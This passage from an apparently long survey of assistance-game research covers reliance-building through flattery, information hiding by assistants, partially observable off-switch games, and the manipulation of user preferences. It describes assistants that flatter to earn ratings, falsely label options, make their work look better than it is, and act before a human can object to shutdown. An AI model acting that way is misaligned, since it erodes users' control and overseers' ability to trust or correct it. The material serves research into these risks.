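Oberman measures a person's power by how much they can guarantee themselves even if the assistant sends the worst possible messages. This guarantee never rises as ε rises, whatever the person wants. The proof assumes that the assistant can recommend anything the person could do unaided, an assumption called Echo. An assistant with more influence can then imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend what the person would have done anyway. Without Echo, more influence can leave the assistant worse off. For example, an assistant that could say only "do B" but wanted the person to do A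 would do better if the person ignored it.

Each message can also change ε, according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds reliance. Suppose reliance doesn't fade (δ = 0). A helpful answer earns the assistant 1 point of approval, and a flattering, slightly less useful one earns 0.9 but has an η of 0.01. People who rely on the assistant also rate it more generously, which adds ε points in every round.

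Starting from ε = 0, one flattering message loses 0.1 points now and adds 0.01 to every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session is 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097. This is less than the loss, so the best policy is always to answer helpfully. In a 16-round session the gain is 0.102, which is more than the loss, so flattery increases the discounted total.

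If the relationship has no end, the best policy is to flatter for the first 64 rounds, until ε passes 47%, and to answer helpfully from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant keeps flattering until ε reaches about 90%. The assistant and its reward function are the same in every case, so testing it in short conversations would not reveal how it behaves in long ones.

This is the basis of the paper's main result, that checking ε only at the start, without considering how long the relationship will last, cannot usefully limit the eventual loss of power. But a fixed cap on ε limits how much of their guarantee people lose, and resetting the assistant's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

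Neither undoes what has already happened. Suppose ε never exceeds 5%, but the assistant keeps steering someone towards a state they can't leave. After 100 rounds, the chance that they have avoided it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem's claim that every message passes the safety check is true by definition, because the check only tests whether a message moves behaviour by more than the current ε, and ε is defined so that no message can. A check against the level certified at the start could catch the assistant using its extra influence. It would still miss the build-up of that influence, because a message can flatter people while telling them to do what they were going to do anyway.

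The assumptions about people matter more. In Oberman's model, reliance grows with flattery and does not depend on whether the advice is good, so an assistant that gives terrible advice loses no influence. Oberman leaves out quality on purpose, to get guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is. Steyvers and Mayer assume almost the opposite. Neither paper tests its assumption on real users, who probably behave in a way that falls between the two.

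Oberman also assumes that the human either obeys a message or ignores it. A real driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves open whether the guarantee falls steadily as ε rises for people who can draw such inferences from advice.

The incentive comes from the assumption that reliant users give higher ratings. Without it, the assistant would never give anything up to build reliance. The numbers in the example are assumed, not measured, so the jump between 15 and 16 rounds shows that a threshold exists but doesn't show how long a real session should be.

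### Using the mistake

All these assistants benefit from knowing how people go wrong, but an accurate model of someone's biases is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them. De Peuter and Kaski's ethical statement warns that an assistant could exploit such biases to weaken a person's control. Their day-trip model offers a mild example. Someone who won't consider a museum two kilometres away might accept a series of stops that each extend the route by 400 metres, until the museum is close enough to suggest. The assistant would have used the bias to get them there, though they may enjoy the museum.

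Similarly, the helper-AI theorem guarantees a larger gain from a given real change in the assistant's policy when the human perceives less of the change. In the experiments, raising the penalty for overriding the assistant also brought results closer to the optimum. In the car example, if the penalty were more than one point, the human would put up with the fast lane and get all 7 points. Dimitrakakis and colleagues write that this penalty has "an important tempering effect".

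That is reassuring only if the assistant is right, which is an assumption of the model. If the human's crash estimates were correct, the assistant's mix of lanes would be worth about 3.2 to the human, compared with 4 for staying in the slow lane. The assistant takes as much risk as it can without being overridden, so the harder it is to override, the more the human can lose if the assistant is wrong.

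It may also be unclear whether the person has made a mistake. Dieckow and Murena's simulated users are drawn to some landmarks and avoid others, but the score depends only on whether they reach the target and how many steps they take. A user who takes a detour past a landmark they like therefore counts as suboptimal, and the assistant tries to talk them out of it. De Peuter and Kaski cite a proof that observing behaviour isn't always enough to tell biases from preferences, so the designer has to decide which is which.

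Even a correct, well-meaning assistant leaves a person dependent on it. Oberman writes that kindness "does not restore the guarantee" and considers an assistant that only tells people to do what they already wanted to do. These people lose nothing, but the amount they would lose if the assistant changed its behaviour increases with ε.

Correcting the false belief avoids some of these problems, since a driver who knew the true crash rates would choose the fast lane unprompted. But the person has to trust the correction, and that trust also lets a false correction mislead them. The forgetful users in Zhu and colleagues' maze believe every reminder, so an assistant could send them to the wrong exit by reminding them of something they never saw.

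## Assistants that control what the human sees

An assistant often decides what evidence reaches the person it helps. A coding assistant chooses which error messages to pass on, and a shopping assistant chooses which products to list. The assistance games described so far leave this out, because both players see the whole state of the world and only the human's preferences are hidden.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that in some games, an assistant that shares the human's goals must keep information from the human for the two to do as well as possible.

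### A game in which neither side sees everything

A partially observable assistance game adds a separate observation for each player to the usual states, actions and shared reward. Each player's observation depends on the new state and on both players' actions, so the assistant may be able to change what the human sees without changing anything else. Each player chooses each action based on their own past observations and actions. As before, only the human knows θ.

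Such a game is as hard to solve as any two-player Dec-POMDP. The shortcuts for ordinary assistance games and the learning guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues both assume that θ is the only private information.

An assistant that shares the human's goals often does best by being open with the human. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs CUDA, software that lets programs run on a graphics processor, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains one point if the installation worked and loses two if it didn't, or do nothing for zero points. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 points on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only if the installation worked and gets 0.5 points on average. The optimal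 assistant therefore turns logging on, even though half the time the log will show that the assistant failed.

An assistant trained on human ratings can have the opposite incentive. Suppose a rater gives 10 for a success message, 0 for a failure message and 6 for an empty log. If success and failure are equally likely, logging earns 5 on average, while leaving the log empty earns 6. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves that when raters see only part of what happened, reinforcement learning from human feedback is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to produce assistants that make their performance look better than it is.

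### What counts as interference

The definition relies on comparing how informative two signals are. One signal is more informative than another if someone with no other knowledge of the state could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but could not do the reverse. A thermometer reading is more informative than a light that shows only "warm" or "cold", because anyone with the reading can work out the colour of the light.

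An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the human a more informative signal. An assistant that fails to report because it is busy putting out a fire is not interfering by this definition, since reporting instead would have had a different effect on the world.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still work out correct probabilities. If a display goes blank on half of all cold days and never on warm ones, a blank display means it is cold. Interference can leave such a human less certain, but it doesn't make their beliefs systematically wrong. The same holds if the human doesn't know the policy but has an accurate prior over the policies the assistant might follow. Most chatbot users have neither, so hidden information could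 easily mislead them.

### Hiding entries to pass on a fact

The central example is again about CUDA. A human asks for a list of ten versions. Only some are available to install, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The human can't see which are compatible. The assistant can, but its only action is to hide versions from the list. The human then picks one and gains a point if it is both available and compatible.

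Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. With the full list, the human has a one in four chance of picking the right one. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, only the compatible one is left and the human always succeeds. By the definition above, this is interference, because hiding an entry doesn't change which versions exist and the full list would give the human more information about what is available. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires it. The human doesn't need to know about the filter, since picking any entry on the list works.

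In the CUDA game, showing the human three more true entries lowers their chance of success from 100% to 25%. This seems to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, which holds that the value of information is never negative. Someone deciding alone can always ignore a new fact and choose as before, so the fact can't lower the best result they can expect.

The theorem assumes that the gaps in someone's information don't depend on anything useful to know. If a random fault had erased three of the four entries, the one left would be compatible only a quarter of the time, and the human would have lost information without gaining any in return. But the assistant chose which entries to hide after seeing which versions were compatible, so the human learns which version is compatible and loses the less useful information about what else is available.

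To capture this, Emmons and colleagues give a second definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's whole policy at a given step. A policy interferes if another policy has the same effects on the world and the reward but gives the human a more informative signal, taking into account how the assistant's choices depend on what it has seen. The filter doesn't interfere by this definition. Always showing the full list is not more informative than filtering, because nobody could turn the full list into the filtered one without knowing which versions are compatible.

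In a starker example, a thermometer by default shows the human a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside, and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has better evidence and overwrites the number with its estimate of the temperature. Writing "12" regardless of the weather would destroy information. Each overwriting action therefore interferes when considered alone, but a policy of always writing the best estimate gives the human more information than the default.

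Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. From all the assistant policies that belong to an optimal pair, they choose the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. If this policy interfered, there would be a more informative policy with the same effects. The human could ignore the extra information and act exactly as before, so the new policy would also be optimal. But it would leave the human less uncertain than the chosen policy does, which contradicts how that policy was chosen.

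The result extends the value-of-information theorem from one decision-maker to two who share a goal. It doesn't hold when players have competing interests, a case where economists have long known that more shared information can make everyone worse off.

The assistant also has no need to hide single entries if it sees nothing that the human doesn't, or if it has a channel wide enough to tell the human everything it has observed. In the first case, it has nothing to pass on, and the human can do the blurring that the argument requires, whatever action the assistant takes. In the second, it can show the full list and say which versions to avoid. Better play by the human doesn't remove the need to hide entries, because the human in the CUDA game was already playing optimally.

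### A false label as a question

An assistant may also interfere because the human knows something the assistant doesn't. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person chooses between two machines on a computing cluster, and the assistant later books a machine for the person. The person cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little whether the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. The right machine is worth 1 point when the person chooses and 10 when the assistant books.

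Suppose both machines on offer have ordinary processors, one AMD and one Intel, and every preference is equally likely. If the assistant labels them honestly, the person picks their favourite brand and gets 1 point. The assistant learns nothing about whether they want a GPU, so it guesses when making the later booking and earns 5 points on average, for a total of 6. If it falsely labels one of the machines as a GPU machine, it learns from the person's choice whether they want a GPU. The person then gets their favourite brand only half the time, which earns 0.5 points on average, but the later booking is always right and earns 10, for a total of 10.5.

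This policy interferes by both definitions, because the assistant isn't passing on anything it knows. It still works if the person knows that some labels are false, because following a true label helps them, and when a label is false, every machine they could pick is equally good on average.

The pair could also earn 10.5 with honest labels if the person used the first choice as a code, picking machine 1 to mean "GPU" and machine 2 to mean "CPU". If the person plays optimally like this, the assistant has no incentive to interfere. But the person would have to override an immediate preference, like the person who fetched a mug for porridge, and agree on the code with the assistant beforehand. Emmons and colleagues think it more plausible that people will act naively, choosing whatever gives the best immediate result when their choice has no other effect on the world.

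A better remedy is a channel that lets the human state their preferences. The person then takes their favourite brand, says which kind of machine they want in future, and gets all 11 points. A channel from the assistant to the human doesn't help, since the assistant is the one who lacks information. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with channels both ways, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the human can take everything at face value.

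Emmons and colleagues argue that the assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking the person a question each time would be a burden. But in their example the false label lowers the value of the first choice by half a point on average, so asking is better whenever the question bothers the person by less than that. The model also has no penalty for the trust lost when the person logs in to a machine labeled as having a GPU and finds that it has none.

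### Leaving out the detail

The third incentive can arise even when neither the human nor the assistant has private information. A Boltzmann-rational human is more likely to choose a worse option when the options are close in value, and an assistant can sometimes prevent this by not revealing how close they are.

In the example, a human chooses between two flags, or settings, for a command. One flag is worth nothing and the other is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better flag. After reading the summary, the human expects the better flag to be worth 4. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

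| What the human reads | Difference they expect | Chance of the wrong flag | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The full page averages (6.99 + 0.73)/2, or 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. The summary interferes by both definitions. The theorem about whole policies doesn't apply, because it assumes the human can ignore unhelpful detail, and this human can't. A communication channel wouldn't help either, since neither the human nor the assistant has anything to add.

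In this example, the incentive is weakest for the least reliable people. When β is below about 0.77, the assistant should show the full page. At β = 0.5, for instance, the full page is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Such a human makes many mistakes in every situation, and the full page helps them avoid the ones that lose 7 points. A more reliable human rarely makes those mistakes anyway. Their remaining mistakes come from carelessness over small differences, which the summary reduces.

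Emmons and colleagues show that this pattern holds for any single decision, as long as the extra detail affects only how much better the best option is. If the detail can also change which option is best, a sufficiently reliable human should have it. A perfectly rational human picks the right flag after reading either page, so the assistant has no incentive to withhold detail. For every finite level of reliability, however, there is some game in which the assistant should withhold detail.

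This result applies to real people only to the extent that the Boltzmann formula describes how they choose. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation represents neither length nor reading. The errors arise entirely because the human chooses less carefully when less is at stake. Under the formula, someone who reads that flag 1 is better by one point still picks flag 2 a quarter of the time, which is not a very convincing account of how people use manuals. Long pages may well cause errors, but showing that would require a separate model and data.

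### What hiding gains and destroys

In the CUDA example, the entries the assistant hid were useless to the human. Usually the human and the assistant both know something useful, so hiding an option wastes what the human knew about it. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one score for every product, and the assistant sees the other score for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest using the scores they can see.

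However many products the assistant hides, it should hide those with the lowest scores on its side, counting a score it can't see as 0.5. If the human always picks the product with the highest visible score, the rules of the game imply these average values.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no scores | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
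| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The more scores an assistant sees, the more products it should hide. It should hide none if it knows nothing, one if it sees two scores, and two or three if it sees all five. Emmons and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 30,000 trials for each setting. They also varied the human's reliability while the assistant saw two scores. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice itself. As the human became more reliable, hiding that many wasted more of the human's knowledge.

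Even at its best, hiding conveys only part of what the assistant knows. If the assistant could tell the human all five of its scores, the average would rise to about 1.48.

### Acting before the human can object

The same problem affects shutdown. The original off-switch result showed that an assistant never loses by waiting for a rational human's decision, but it assumed that the assistant knew nothing relevant that the human didn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies what happens when the human has limited information.

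Suppose an assistant wants to install an update. It can see whether the update has been tested, and the human can see whether the server is busy. A tested update is worth 4. An untested one is worth 2 on a quiet server and −6 on a busy one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the assistant and the human can't communicate.

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human allows updates on a quiet server, where they are worth 3 on average, and stops them on a busy one, where they would average −1. The overall average is 1.5. If the assistant instead installs tested updates at once and waits for approval only on untested ones, the human knows that any update awaiting approval is untested, and stops it when the server is busy. This raises the average to 2.5. So an assistant with exactly the human's goals should sometimes act without giving even a perfectly rational human the chance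 to stop it.

In this example, the assistant could also get 2.5 by always waiting and reporting what it had seen. But Garber and colleagues find that simple interventions meant to make an assistant defer can backfire when information is incomplete. A Berkeley dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, covers shutdown, interference and the deceptive effects of training an assistant on human ratings in one framework.

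### Judging an assistant by what it hides

An assistant that shares the human's goals would remove a version of CUDA from a list if the version were incompatible, while one that favours a particular supplier would remove it if it came from a competitor. If both assistants would have hidden this entry with the same probability, an auditor who sees it removed learns nothing about which kind of assistant removed it. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to interfere with what humans see for a mixture of good and bad reasons.

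The auditor can learn more by asking what the assistant knew and what else it could have done. A benign explanation is less plausible if the assistant could have asked about the human's preferences instead of testing them, and either had no private information or could have shared it with the human. Even then, hiding something doesn't prove bad intent, because the theorems show only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference in these situations. Other optimal pairs may interfere, for example by hiding a fact that the human has no use for.

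A record of many decisions is better evidence. If an auditor later learns which versions were compatible and finds that the assistant hid the incompatible ones and almost no others, favouritism becomes a poor explanation. But the auditor needs the assistant's private information, which the user lacked.

Designers can also provide good communication channels in both directions and forbid interference. If the channels can carry everything either side has observed, this rule doesn't lower the best result that a rational human and an assistant with the same goals can achieve. It might lower the best result for a Boltzmann-rational human. An assistant with different goals could use the channels to lie.

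An absence of interference also doesn't show that an assistant is being open, because the definition counts only signals that are strictly less informative than an alternative. Suppose an assistant can show the human either a new error message or the version number of the operating system, which they already know, but not both. Showing the version number doesn't count as interference, because nobody could work it out from the error message. Emmons and colleagues regard this as a minor flaw that doesn't affect their results. They are right about the theorems, but the flaw is more serious for an auditor, since an assistant could keep someone uninformed for a long time by telling them true things they already knew.

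## Humans whose preferences are unsettled

The people in the earlier models know what they want, even when they misjudge how to get it, but real people often have to find out what they want. Someone arranging a new desk may try the lamp on the left for a week before deciding that it belongs on the right. An assistant that treats the first week's choices as settled preferences will keep moving the lamp back to the left.

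Preferences can also be unsettled because the assistant's actions change them, or because a person cares about two things that cannot be measured on the same scale.

### Helping someone find out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who learns their own tastes by experience. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options that pay out at random, each with its own fixed average. The player has to balance trying unfamiliar options against returning to the best one so far.

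In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an option.
2. The assistant chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees what the assistant chose and how rewarding it was.

The assistant never sees the reward, only the human's suggestions and its own choices. The human's tastes are fixed, as in an assistance game, but neither the human nor the assistant knows them at the start. Regret is measured against choosing the best option every time.

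Helping someone who already knows their tastes is easy. If the person suggests the best option more often than any other, the assistant can choose whatever they have suggested most often so far, and its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Suppose the average rewards of two options differ by 0.2, and the person suggests the better one nine times in ten. Chan and colleagues' formula then gives a limit of 0.2/(√0.9 − √0.1)², or half a point. A player who has to learn the rewards from experience can't always do this well, because on some problems the regret of any strategy grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

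The same assistant can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to a person, while coffee, which is new to them, is worth 1 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The person asks for coffee first, and from then on for whichever drink has the better average so far. If the first cup of coffee is worth nothing, which happens one time in five, they ask for tea next. An assistant that settles ties in favour of the latest request then brings tea. The person never tastes coffee again, so they never change their mind, and they lose an average of 0.3 points in every later round. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur with one familiar option and one unknown one.

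A better assistant sometimes brings coffee even when the person asks for something else. It never stops trying every option, but it does so less and less often, and otherwise brings what the person has requested most often. The average regret per round then approaches zero if the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far. The assistant thus compensates for both the person's reluctance to experiment and their random mistakes.

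### Why a better learner can make a worse partner

One simple strategy, "win–stay, lose–shift", is to repeat the last choice if it earned a reward and otherwise switch to another at random. This works poorly for someone choosing alone. If one option gives a point 80% of the time and the other 40%, they choose the worse one in a quarter of rounds, however long they play, and average a tenth of a point less per round than if they always chose the better one.

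This person is ideal for an assistant, though. When every reward is either 1 or 0, the human suggests repeating the last choice if its reward was 1 and switching if it was 0. The assistant therefore knows every reward the human has received and can use the best strategy available to a player who sees the rewards directly. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can achieve the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit problem.

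A human who learns more sensibly from experience may give an assistant less information about their preferences. Someone who has enjoyed most of 50 cups of coffee will ask for coffee again after a bad one. This works well for a person choosing alone, but an assistant can infer almost nothing from the request about whether they liked the latest cup.

The information in the human's suggestions limits what any assistant can achieve. Suppose one of N equally likely options is best, and the assistant is to choose wrongly with probability at most f. The suggestions so far must then contain at least

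(1 − f) × log₂N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 1,024 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 bits. The human can only pass on what they have experienced, so an assistant that settles on its best guess too early also cuts off its own supply of information.

To test these results, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each of several kinds of learner, then trained another on the assumption that the human already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake. The table gives the average change in total reward compared with the human playing alone.

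| How the human chooses | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant that assumes the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win–stay, lose–shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic estimates with noise, a model of real people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
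| A near-optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win–stay, lose–shift had a regret of 3.5 with its own assistant, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy playing alone. The near-optimal rule's small loss comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that copied every suggestion would have lost nothing.

Across a wider set of strategies, regret with an assistant was lower when the first five suggestions contained more information about the best option (correlation −0.82). Strategies with less randomness were generally easier to help. But knowing that the human is learning isn't enough for an assistant to help. The learner in the first row did worse with every assistant trained for someone else than with no assistant.

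In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act or let the human act. It learned to try the options evenly at first to give the human some experience, then let the human choose for a while, and finally take over with the option the human seemed to prefer. The assistant that assumed the human already knew the best option skipped the first stage.

All these learners were simulated. Lawrence Chan has since reviewed the paper rather critically. Chan still thinks the central idea is right and regards the failure of assistants that ignore learning as the main result, but worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. Chan now considers it obvious that informative humans make better partners. The paper also gives little guidance on building a model of human learning into a practical system, because the neural networks found their policies by trial and error. Chan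 would now replace most of the other theorems with one simple application that uses data from real people.

### The heroin example

The human's tastes in the bandit problem can be discovered, but the assistant can't change them. Many other models also assume that preferences are fixed or, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, that nature sets the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of how an assistant that believes this can still act as a manipulative one would.

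The assistant can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and it infers what they want from what they do next. At first it is more than 90% sure that the person dislikes heroin, so it leaves them alone. Then it learns that people desperately seek more heroin after a forced dose and mildly avoid it without one.

The assistant assumes that people act rationally on preferences they have always had. The only preference on its list that explains both reactions is that the person strongly wants heroin if the assistant forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. On Armstrong's scale, satisfying a strong desire is worth 2 and a mild one is worth 1, so the assistant forces heroin on the person.

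The assistant models the person as having had this conditional preference all along, so it aims only to choose the branch that scores higher, not to change what the person wants. But the drug has replaced the person's original preference. Further observation won't correct the mistake, because some sufficiently complicated preference fits any behaviour. In this example, the assistant becomes dangerous by learning to predict people better.

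A critic objected in the comments on Armstrong's post that the evidence doesn't support the assistant's conclusion. The person never gets to choose between a forced dose and being left alone, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. Subtracting 1,000 points from every outcome that follows a forced dose wouldn't change any prediction about the person's behaviour, but it would reverse the assistant's decision. That decision therefore depends on the assistant's prior beliefs, such as whether an addict's craving means that having heroin is wonderful or that being without it is terrible.

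The critic also disputed that the assistant creates easily satisfied preferences. An addict might want twice as much heroin as the assistant can supply. The new preference counts for so much in the example because it is intense, not because it is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong agreed that utilities need a common scale before anyone can compare them. He had used the intensity of people's behaviour as that scale, a natural choice but a bad one here. So the objection shows that the harmful result isn't inevitable, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to leave the person alone. That would take other evidence, such as the person trying to prevent the injection when they can.

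### Which preferences should count

An assistant that knows it can change people's preferences avoids Armstrong's mistake, but it still needs to know which preferences to serve. To study this, Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward MDP, which extends the MDP with a variable θ for the person's state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change both θ and the outside world. An assistant influences the person if its actions change the probabilities of the different ways their reward function could develop, compared with doing nothing.

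One of their test cases is Bob, whose assistant could turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Another is Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate every further step of that life at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have and find a problem with each.

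| What the assistant aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The most reward by the person's preferences at each moment | It converts Bob, whose later satisfaction outweighs his first objection |
| The most reward by the person's final preferences | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| The most reward by the person's initial preferences | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, and if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way |
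| The most reward by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | It still makes Derek a poet |
| The most reward at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | It can't help anyone grow, and often can't do anything |
| The most immediate reward | It serves clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
| The most reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is, and it may still make Derek a poet |
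| An improvement on doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under the third objective, the assistant serves only the human's initial preferences, so it gains nothing directly from changing them. But they can still change, because satisfying a preference can destroy it. This happens to Derek, and the assistant would keep him writing poems for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

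Some existing systems come close to the first two objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is closer to the first, because it adds up people's reactions at each moment. A chatbot that learns from human ratings is closer to the second, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such chatbots flatter people.

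Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem. Planning only one step ahead protects Bob from an assistant with the first objective, but it also leads an assistant to favor clickbait, because clickbait drives people away only later. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the assistant can get more reward per step in the long run by changing the person than it ever could otherwise, an assistant with the first objective will always change them, whether or not they would have agreed, provided it plans far enough ahead.

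The last objective in the table is ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be replaced by another that scores higher under some reward function and no lower under the rest. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. It permits no influence on Bob, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theory, and that seems right.

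But suppose the assistant could instead introduce Bob to exercise classes, which he would hate at first and then love. The numbers could be the same, yet doing nothing would now seem overcautious. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem isn't always enough to determine which influence is acceptable. Better data wouldn't solve this, because their analysis already assumes that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and what causes each change. They are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

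### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They see influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, and propose that designers control it, as an engineer controls a process that would otherwise drift.

Their model tracks the state of the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences, which have several layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values. It also separates the assistant's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames its options, because the company that designs the app is responsible for that part. The assistant maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits:

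- It should not cause lasting conflict between the layers, for example by helping someone earn more for their family at the expense of ever seeing them.
- The person should endorse the outcome at the end.
- Preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind the preferences should not, on average, become less accurate.
- The less certain the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it should protect their future options, which other researchers make the assistant's whole aim.

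Bob's case shows why one limit wouldn't be enough. The second limit doesn't protect him, because once converted he endorses his conversion. The fourth does, if the designers can tell that the conspiracy theories are false and can measure what Bob believes. But the fourth limit wouldn't protect Derek if he already knows how unhappy poetry will make him.

The third limit is the most direct. At each time t, it measures the influence of a policy π relative to a baseline policy π₀ as

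Δ(t) = d(average preferences at t under π, average preferences at t under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance. The total over time must stay within a budget, and no single value may exceed a cap. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching assistant it could be a human tutor, which would allow pupils to develop new interests.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures how far preferences are from the baseline at time t. The cap therefore allows a sudden jump that stays below it but rules out a slow drift that eventually exceeds it. Also, because the formula compares averages, an assistant that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could have a measured influence of zero.

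Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch. They leave open how to choose the distance, the baseline and the size of each limit, and they report no experiments. Their approach is more flexible than a ban on influence, but they acknowledge that the designer still has to decide which changes are good. The designer now makes that decision by setting the limits instead of by choosing the objective.

### When two goods have no common scale

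In the models so far, a person has one utility function at a time, which gives every outcome a number. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, says that a rational person picks the option with the highest average utility. The theory requires their preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or are indifferent between them. It also requires the Archimedean property, which rules out one good being infinitely more important than another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, argues that a safe assistant has to drop both requirements.

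Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. Job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for free time, and job B scores 5 for pay and 7 for free time. If the person has no settled view of how much free time is worth in money, neither job is better and their preferences are incomplete. This differs from indifference, because a tiny pay rise at either job would make an indifferent person prefer that job but wouldn't give this person a preference.

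If the person has to choose anyway, they might settle on a rough weight for pay that differs from day to day. With weight w on pay and 1 − w on free time, job A is worth 3 + 5w and job B is worth 7 − 2w, so the person picks A when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, they pick A about 64% of the time and B about 36%.

An assistant that models the person as having one fixed utility function will treat this variation as error. Suppose it is certain that the true weight is 0.6, which makes job A worth 6 and job B worth 5.8. Letting the person choose is then worth about 5.93 on average, less than choosing job A for them. As in the off-switch game, an assistant that is certain of the person's utility function has no reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. The paper concludes that forcing people to choose can make rational people look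 irrational, and notes that developers usually collect preference data for chatbots by forcing such choices.

The proposed remedy is to let people say they can't compare two options, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. The paper proves that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning no other action is better by every utility function. This is weaker than proving that the assistant should defer, because acting alone may not be dominated either.

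A defender of expected utility can reply that the assistant's certainty causes the problem. Suppose the assistant keeps a single utility function but treats the weight as really varying, with only the person knowing its value on the day. Letting the person choose is then worth about 6.09 on average, compared with 6 for always picking job A. Under the paper's theorems, an uncertain assistant can also defer to a human who makes mistakes. Incomplete preferences may well describe people more accurately, but the example doesn't show that an assistant needs them to defer.

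### An instruction that always comes first

The argument against the Archimedean property concerns shutdown. An assistant should switch off when told to, should not switch itself off when told to stay on, and should otherwise do its job well. One way to achieve this is to add a bonus to its utility for doing whatever the shutdown instruction requires. The bonus must depend on the instruction, because an assistant that valued being off would try to cause its own shutdown, and one that valued being on would try to prevent it.

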